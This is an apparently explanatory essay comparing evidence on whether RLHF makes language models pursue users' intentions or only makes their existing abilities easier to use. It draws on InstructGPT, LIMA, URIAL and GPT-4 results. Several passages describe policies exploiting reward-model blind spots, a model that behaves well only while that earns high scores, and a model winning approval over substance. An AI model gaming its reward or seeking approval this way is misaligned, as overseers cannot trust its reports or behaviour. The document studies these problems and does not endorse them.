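# Does RLHF Align Language Models, or Make Them Easier to Use?

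## How RLHF works and what it means for a model to be aligned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare two or more outputs and say which is better. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the original system towards outputs that this model scores highly. The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when researchers used it to teach agents to play Atari games. From 2019, researchers applied it to language models, at first for narrow jobs such as summarising text. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released at the end of 2022.

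RLHF is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. Most readers can say which of two explanations is clearer, for example, though nobody has a formula for clarity. For the same reason, many researchers have seen RLHF as a tool for alignment, the project of getting AI systems to do what people want. Others think it mostly makes models pleasant and convenient. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "aligned" to mean different things.

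### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of documents, mostly web pages. It continues a prompt with likely text, which is not always an answer when the prompt is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The book also compares how two models continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training (all the training that comes after the base model),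 gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed language models' failure to follow instructions to the training objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work. They called this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their base model, GPT-3, could do many of the things users asked for, but only with careful prompting.

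### The three steps

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 labelers, contractors paid to write example answers or to say which of several outputs is better.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The training objective was still next-token prediction, but the text now consisted entirely of requests with suitable answers, so the most likely continuation of a request became an answer to it.

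Next came the reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

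When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices labelers actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

Only the gap between a reward model's scores matters, since adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. The gap measures how reliably people pick one answer over another, not how much better it is. If nine in ten labelers favour the tidier of two layouts, but only six in ten spot a factual error and mark it down, the layout is worth a gap of about 2.2 and the error about 0.4, however much the error might harm someone who relies on the answer.

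The last step is reinforcement learning. The SFT model, which the literature now calls the policy, answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the high scorers. No human looks at these answers. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The number β sets how heavily moving away from the starting model is penalised, so 1/β measures the strength of the optimisation.

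There are two reasons to use the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from them ends up being optimised for meaningless scores. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a reason that would hold even if the reward were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, because any variety would lower its average reward. The paper lists experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive.

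With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

Take a prompt with three possible answers and set β to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
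| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

C has the highest reward, but B ends up the most likely answer because C's starting probability was so low. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with a KL penalty of 0.30, for a net of 0.76. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Halving β to 0.5 makes C the most likely answer, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 for A, B and C.

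Korbak and colleagues interpret this solution as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this view, RLHF reweights answers the model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. At β = 1, an answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward almost 14 points higher than that of a near-certain answer to become equally likely. The formula therefore favors answers that were already likely, but real training only approximates it, so this does not prove that RLHF can teach nothing new.

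The exponential also magnifies differences in reward. A reward gap of 1, which means labelers prefer one answer 73% of the time, multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer over the other by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The model can therefore end up almost always giving the preferred answer, even though labelers chose the other one 27% of the time.

A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), aims for the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the policy's own probabilities, relative to the starting model's, serve as the reward. They then fitted the policy directly to the labelers' choices.

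### Being preferred, being aligned, being usable

These formulas describe what labelers choose and include no term for what the user wanted. Success by this measure is called preference satisfaction, which means producing outputs that the people judging them choose or rate highly.

Intent alignment is a different property, and its best-known definition comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on both the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still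 aligned by this definition.

Conversely, a model might do exactly what its user intended because this has earned high scores so far, and do something else once that would score higher. Doing what the user intended is therefore distinct from both being preferred and trying to do what the user intended. It is also the easiest of the three to test, at least on tasks where somebody can check the result. When nobody can check, it matters a great deal whether the model is trying.

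Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what counts as a motive in a machine, and he warns against inferring it from the training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people spend their lives maximising it. He considers "what H wants" even harder to pin down than "trying". Intent is also hard to test, because a model that is badly wrong about what its user wants may behave just like one that is after something else. Evidence about intent alignment is therefore nearly always indirect, and an experiment has to create a situation in which a model trying to help would act differently from one trying to score well.

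Usability is how easily an ordinary user can get a model to apply the abilities it has, without special prompting. GPT-3 was poor in this respect. To give it a fair chance in comparisons, two researchers on the InstructGPT project held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the introductory text that would best get it to follow instructions. A customer who wants a short story should not have to do that. But making a model easier to use does not in itself give it better motives, or even new skills.

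Ouyang and colleagues set out to make models "act in accordance with the user's intention", and their main measurement was labelers' preference ratings. They acknowledged that this measurement differed from their goal, and that the preferences were those of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than "human values" at large.

Intention is only one of the things an AI system might align with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six and identifies problems with each.

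| Target | What the system does | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literalism: King Midas got precisely what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | Addiction, malice, and people who have learned to expect little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
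| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Theft may be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose |

Gabriel favours the last row, with principles that people of differing moral views could accept as fair. RLHF is closest to the third row, except that the preferences usually belong to a labeler who will never use the answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes reliance on preferences as the usual practice and warns that they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences can serve as proxies for our values but should never be the target. These are objections to the goal, and whether a model meets them is separate from how well it understands and serves its user's wishes.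 Experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether RLHF gets a model to try to do what its user intends, and to succeed.

### From the user's intention to the policy

Between the person who wants something and the model that responds there is a chain:

user's intention → labeler's guess at it → label → reward model → policy

Labelers first had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told them to do their best and to skip prompts that were very unclear. The labelers had only the text to go on, since nobody asked the users what they meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers' guesses could differ from what the users intended.

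Even when the guess is correct, the label may be wrong, because the labeler may miss an error or follow instructions that put something else first. Labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling InstructGPT's training data. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

It is often unclear what a label is supposed to represent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for; they may be giving evidence about some fact, including what a community finds offensive; or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public would. If labelers extend the designers' judgment, their disagreement is noise and the designers can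 overrule them, but if they have authority, disagreement is part of what they were asked to express. Coyne finds that developers mix these roles, generally without saying so. Guessing at a stranger's intention seems closest to giving evidence, since there is a fact about what the user wanted, but the labeler has no direct knowledge of it.

The reward model then combines everything that influenced the labeler, including accuracy, tone, length, formatting and mood, into one number. It does this imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, about 73%. Higher accuracy would not settle much either. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on post-training, calls reward-model accuracy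 "a proxy for a proxy", since what matters is the final policy.

The policy can score well in ways that no labeler intended. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models have blind spots, which a policy can exploit during training. With enough optimisation against the reward model, real quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Even if a policy earns high scores by giving good answers to every training prompt, we can't infer its motives from those scores, because the reward depends only on the answer.

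Careless clicks and honest differences of opinion tend to average out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but errors that labelers share do not. The reward model learns to score those errors as quality, and the exponential then amplifies them.

### What RLHF means in 2026

Human comparisons are now only one part of post-training. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes post-training as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests. For several recent models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers first trained specialist models, nine in Kimi's case, and then trained a single model to match them all. AI systems also now do much of the judging. A human comparison costs a dollar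 or more, while one by a leading model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks the answer that better fits a written principle. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies. For tasks with no checkable answer, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. Companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. Given what happens to shared errors, it is not obvious that the reduction in noise justifies the added bias.

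All this changes the chain but doesn't remove it. A written specification replaces the labeler's guess, but somebody still has to write it and a grader still has to apply it. A program that runs tests removes the guessing, but only for what the tests cover. Lambert thinks that RLHF has also drifted from aligning models with human preferences to making them effective, and notes that outsiders have little means of checking whether a finished model reflects the specification its labelers received. These changes also make the behaviour of a 2026 model, good or bad, weak evidence about RLHF in particular, unless someone has compared versions of the model from before and after that stage.

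There are three views of what RLHF achieves. The most favourable is that it brings models closer to what users want, because labelers' judgments, though flawed, carry a good deal of information about what users mean. A more modest view is that the base model already had the abilities and RLHF makes them easier to use. Critics argue that a model trained on approval learns to win approval, and that this matches doing what the user intends only as far as the grader can tell the two apart.

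## The case that RLHF brings models closer to what users want

The case for RLHF starts with two problems in training a model to predict human-written text. The objective doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless change of synonym, and the model learns from poor writing as well as good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should train for the quality of the output instead. OpenAI's post about the same research, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says more bluntly that "we don't want our models to imitate humans".

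Comparisons let people correct for this. A labeler can mark down the invented fact and ignore the synonym. She can also recognise a better summary than she could write, so a model that learns from her choices might outdo the people who supplied its examples. Those who hold this view expect a model trained on labelers' choices to do what users ask more often, including on requests that no labeler saw, and they need not assume that the model has good motives.

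The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. They still matter because the researchers compared models before and after RLHF.

### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They trained models to imitate those summaries, then applied RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were only average. This time the researchers trained about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

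Labelers compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those of a model about ten times larger that had learned only by imitation 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was 70%. Part of this preference was due to length, since labelers liked longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 65%. Labelers gave the larger RLHF model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its imitation-only counterpart and 23% for the posters' summaries.

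The reward model seems to have learned about more than style. When the researchers reversed people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. The model was less reliable when the improvement made the summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

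The improvement also carried over to news articles, which are longer than Reddit posts and written in a very different style. Without further training, the larger RLHF model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. But those summaries were a weak standard, since labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The Reddit summaries were not a strong standard either. Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues did not run the most informative comparison, which was to spend the same budget on high-quality written examples and train a model to imitate them. Their experiment shows that learning from labelers' choices beats imitating Reddit users, but it might not beat imitating good writers. Summaries also got worse once the optimisation became too strong.

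### Requests from real customers

Summarising is a single task with a fairly clear standard, but two years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the many kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made. Labelers wrote some of the prompts, but most came from customers trying an early version of InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface. Nearly half the prompts (46%) were requests for new text, such as a story, while 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model on prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data.

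Labelers ranked the full InstructGPT first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen introductory text, and plain GPT-3. In direct comparisons between 175-billion-parameter models, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the introductory text 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase".

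Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so a good prompt closed about half the distance between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The other half is better evidence that RLHF brings models closer to what users want, since the researchers searched for a good prompt and still did not close it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of its own labelers, and whether GPT-3 had been put at a disadvantage by prompts written for InstructGPT. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The new labelers came from the same agencies as the old ones, though, so the general public might still disagree with them.

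Besides stating their preferences, labelers answered more specific questions, which come closer to measuring whether the model did what the user intended. InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where answers should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%.

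The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both resulting models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections favor tasks that a program can easily mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

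InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, even though over 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it involved code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to follow instructions in general. However, they picked the prompts by hand and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded, and it often answered in English when the request was in another language.

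### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each add

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. In these comparisons, supervised fine-tuning helped about as much as a good prompt, and reinforcement learning improved on both, although labelers rated the SFT model above prompted GPT-3 when each was compared with a common baseline. The comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model is a little unfair to supervised fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning used rankings for 33,000 prompts as well as the written answers, and about twelve times as much computing power.

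*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the models, gives results for each stage on more specific measures.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Outputs with invented content | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

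Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the reduction in toxicity, most of the gain in appropriateness, and the whole reduction in invented content, which reinforcement learning then partly reversed. InstructGPT's rate of invented content is 17% in the post and 21% in the paper, both more than twice the SFT model's 8%. The difference may partly reflect length, since a short answer has less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was giving very short or degenerate answers in their toxicity tests. Still, labelers preferred the model that made more things up, which complicates using their preferences as a measure of what users want.

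TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. It shows the opposite pattern, with the whole gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section, which relies on human ratings, they call the improvement "small but significant".

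In the post, the score nearly doubles, but only to 0.41. According to the paper's acknowledgements, two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that automatic scoring overstated the gains. The automatic scores also depended heavily on the prompt. At 175 billion parameters, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 69% with a simple question-and-answer prompt, but only from 24% to 32% when the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Human raters found the smallest InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The larger models improved, but "twice as often" is too strong as a general summary.

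Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the stages more carefully. They tested versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. Besides SFT and RLHF, they tested best-of-16, which takes 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This method uses the labelers' comparisons without reinforcement learning, so it helps show whether an improvement comes from the comparisons or from the reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of humans.

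RLHF and best-of-16 each beat SFT on summaries and instructions. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries, but worse on instructions. A good part of RLHF's advantage therefore seems to come from having a reward model to choose between answers, including answers the SFT model could already give. Reinforcement learning is more practical because the finished model needs to write only one answer instead of 16.

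Kirk and colleagues then tried inputs unlike the training data. On news articles, the performance of all three methods fell by similar amounts. The same was true for a moderately different set of instructions, although RLHF's win rate against SFT in direct comparisons rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The clearest difference was on instructions with several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today, where RLHF held up much better than SFT. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be why RLHF models do so well with real users, who often ask for things that the training data did not cover.

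A small human evaluation makes the result for news less certain. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's news summaries better than the reference summaries 24% of the time, and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human labelers, who judged 25 summaries from each model, preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. With so few summaries, a ten-point gap could easily arise by chance, and Stiennon and colleagues did find that people preferred RLHF summaries of news. But some of the advantage Kirk and colleagues measured may come from using GPT-4 as the judge.

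RLHF also made the output less varied. For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from each model, and the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Increasing the KL penalty, which in theory should restore variety, reduced it further and made the summaries worse. The lack of variety matters to a user who wants ten different ideas for a story, or who wants something most labelers would not.

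Later research has complicated the picture without overturning it. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reported that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity, so researchers need to look beyond the reinforcement learning stage. In October 2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training* examined models' collapse onto default answers and the difficulty of steering them towards other perspectives.

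The evidence on generalisation has grown more slowly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, noted that nobody had thoroughly compared how RLHF and SFT change with scale. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues proved that, with a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, the error in generalising from n examples has a bound proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound. The theorem covers only RLHF, so it does not show an advantage over SFT.

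### Whose wishes, and which ones

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labelers whose preferences InstructGPT learned were not its users and were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also noted that the users were not typical of the public, since for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Many users were developers building products for others, and a developer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, so most of the data could not show where labelers disagreed.

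The researchers' own wishes also influenced the model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits.

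InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but about as toxic without that instruction. When prompted for maximally biased and offensive language, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the SFT model of the same size.

This last result is bad for safety, but it fits the claim that RLHF makes models do what users want. A user who asks for offensive text and gets it has received what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was the tendency to follow even harmful instructions. They left it to later work to determine when a model should refuse.

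In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic narrowed the gap between labeler and user. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about tasks they chose themselves, and at each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The person judging a reply had therefore made the request and didn't have to guess what someone else meant. However, the crowdworkers were paid to think of requests, so they may not have needed the answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, so that the researchers could train the model to avoid such replies. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

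Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would consider less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Training on both kinds of data produced assistants that were still very helpful and much less harmful. The conflict was milder in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

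Before RLHF, Bai and colleagues only built the effect of a prompt into the model. They did not fine-tune it on human-written answers, so such fine-tuning cannot explain their results. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real work. In tests of race and religion, RLHF made the larger models' text more positive about every group but did not remove bias. Larger models also kept or improved their scores on most standard benchmarks, while smaller models' scores fell.

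A 2023 open-source replication of the summarisation and dialogue experiments found human preference rates comparable to the originals. *Constitutional AI*, published in 2022, described an assistant trained on judgments of harm from an AI system instead of from human labelers. Crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained on the earlier human data. This supports the idea that training on comparisons can make a model more helpful and less harmful. But it also suggests that a model can already contain much of the information about what people consider harmful before labelers judge any examples.

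## The case that RLHF makes existing abilities easier to use

A base model can continue a question in many ways, only some of which answer it. According to the more modest view of RLHF, post-training makes the model reply by default as a careful and polite expert would. The model gains little knowledge or skill, but users no longer need a clever prompt to get a good answer.

If RLHF works by making existing abilities easier to use, a little training, or even a good prompt, should turn a base model into a decent assistant. RLHF should also make little difference on tests where the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants.

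### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, by which they mean post-training, teaches the model which formats to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

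Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58%, and DaVinci003's 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, training on better answers and more varied prompts improved results, but training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

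LIMA's fine-tuning data contained no conversations, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so LIMA probably had the ability already.

The comparison with DaVinci003 provides limited evidence because the two models started from different base models. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LLaMA 65B, so they could not measure what it would have added. Their percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour, and crowdworkers preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. LIMA was also less robust than commercial models. It responded unsafely to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, and gave instructions for sedating a neighbour's barking dog.

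### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7b-chat, which had been through both SFT and RLHF, with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token (a word or word fragment). At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

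Where the models' predictions differed, the token was often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" or "Remember", or part of a refusal or safety warning. The predictions mostly matched on factual content, and differed less as an answer went on. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had received only SFT, gave similar results, so the pattern is not specific to RLHF.

However, counting tokens can understate the change. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and a few of those can determine the rest. If the tuned model begins with "I cannot" where the base model would have begun with "Sure", the base model would still choose many of the same tokens after that, because it would be continuing a refusal. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a few of a base model's tokens with those chosen by a version trained with reinforcement learning. On one competition math problem, the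 base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions. With the replacements, it checked for the overlap and got the right answer.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get assistant behaviour from base models by prompting alone. Their 671-word prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example questions with answers. The example answers restate the question, often give a numbered list, and end with a summary. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table shows average scores out of 5.

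| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

On the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' tuning. This may help explain why prompting had closed only about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, since a weaker base model has fewer abilities for a prompt to bring out. But Lin and colleagues had modelled their examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the graders were OpenAI models, which may have scored that style higher. However, people comparing pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

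*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each request has a follow-up. On the first request, URIAL came close to the official tuned versions but matched them only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the follow-up, perhaps because its examples contained no follow-ups. The paper also reports that base models could follow instructions without any examples with the right sampling settings, which supports the idea that the ability comes from pretraining. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

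### GPT-4's exam scores before and after post-training

Exam scores provide another test of the hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The prompts included worked examples, so the base model could see what kind of answer to give. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

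Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. These were the largest changes in each direction:

| Exam | Questions | Base | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
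| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Scores also rose on the LSAT, GRE Verbal, AP Physics and all three sommelier exams, and fell on SAT Math, AP Biology, AP US History and a medical self-assessment. Most of these changes amount to a few questions. The gain on AMC 12 was three questions, for example, and the loss on AP Microeconomics was four. I would not read much into individual exams, but the average is good evidence that post-training left this kind of ability about the same.

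OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers because it thought the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would give it an advantage. That advantage is usability, and the design of the multiple-choice test mostly removed it.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, found a small loss instead. Across 14 sets of medical questions, the base model generally did 3–5% better than the released one. On practice questions for Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam, the base model scored 90.6% and the released model 84.8%. When the prompt included five example questions with answers, the scores were 91.5% and 89.5%. Examples narrowed the gap on all six parts of the official practice material, so some of the missing knowledge was probably still in the released model but harder to reach. The two comparisons may have had different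 results partly because Nori and colleagues made the models answer immediately with a single letter, whereas OpenAI let them write an explanation first.

### The alignment tax

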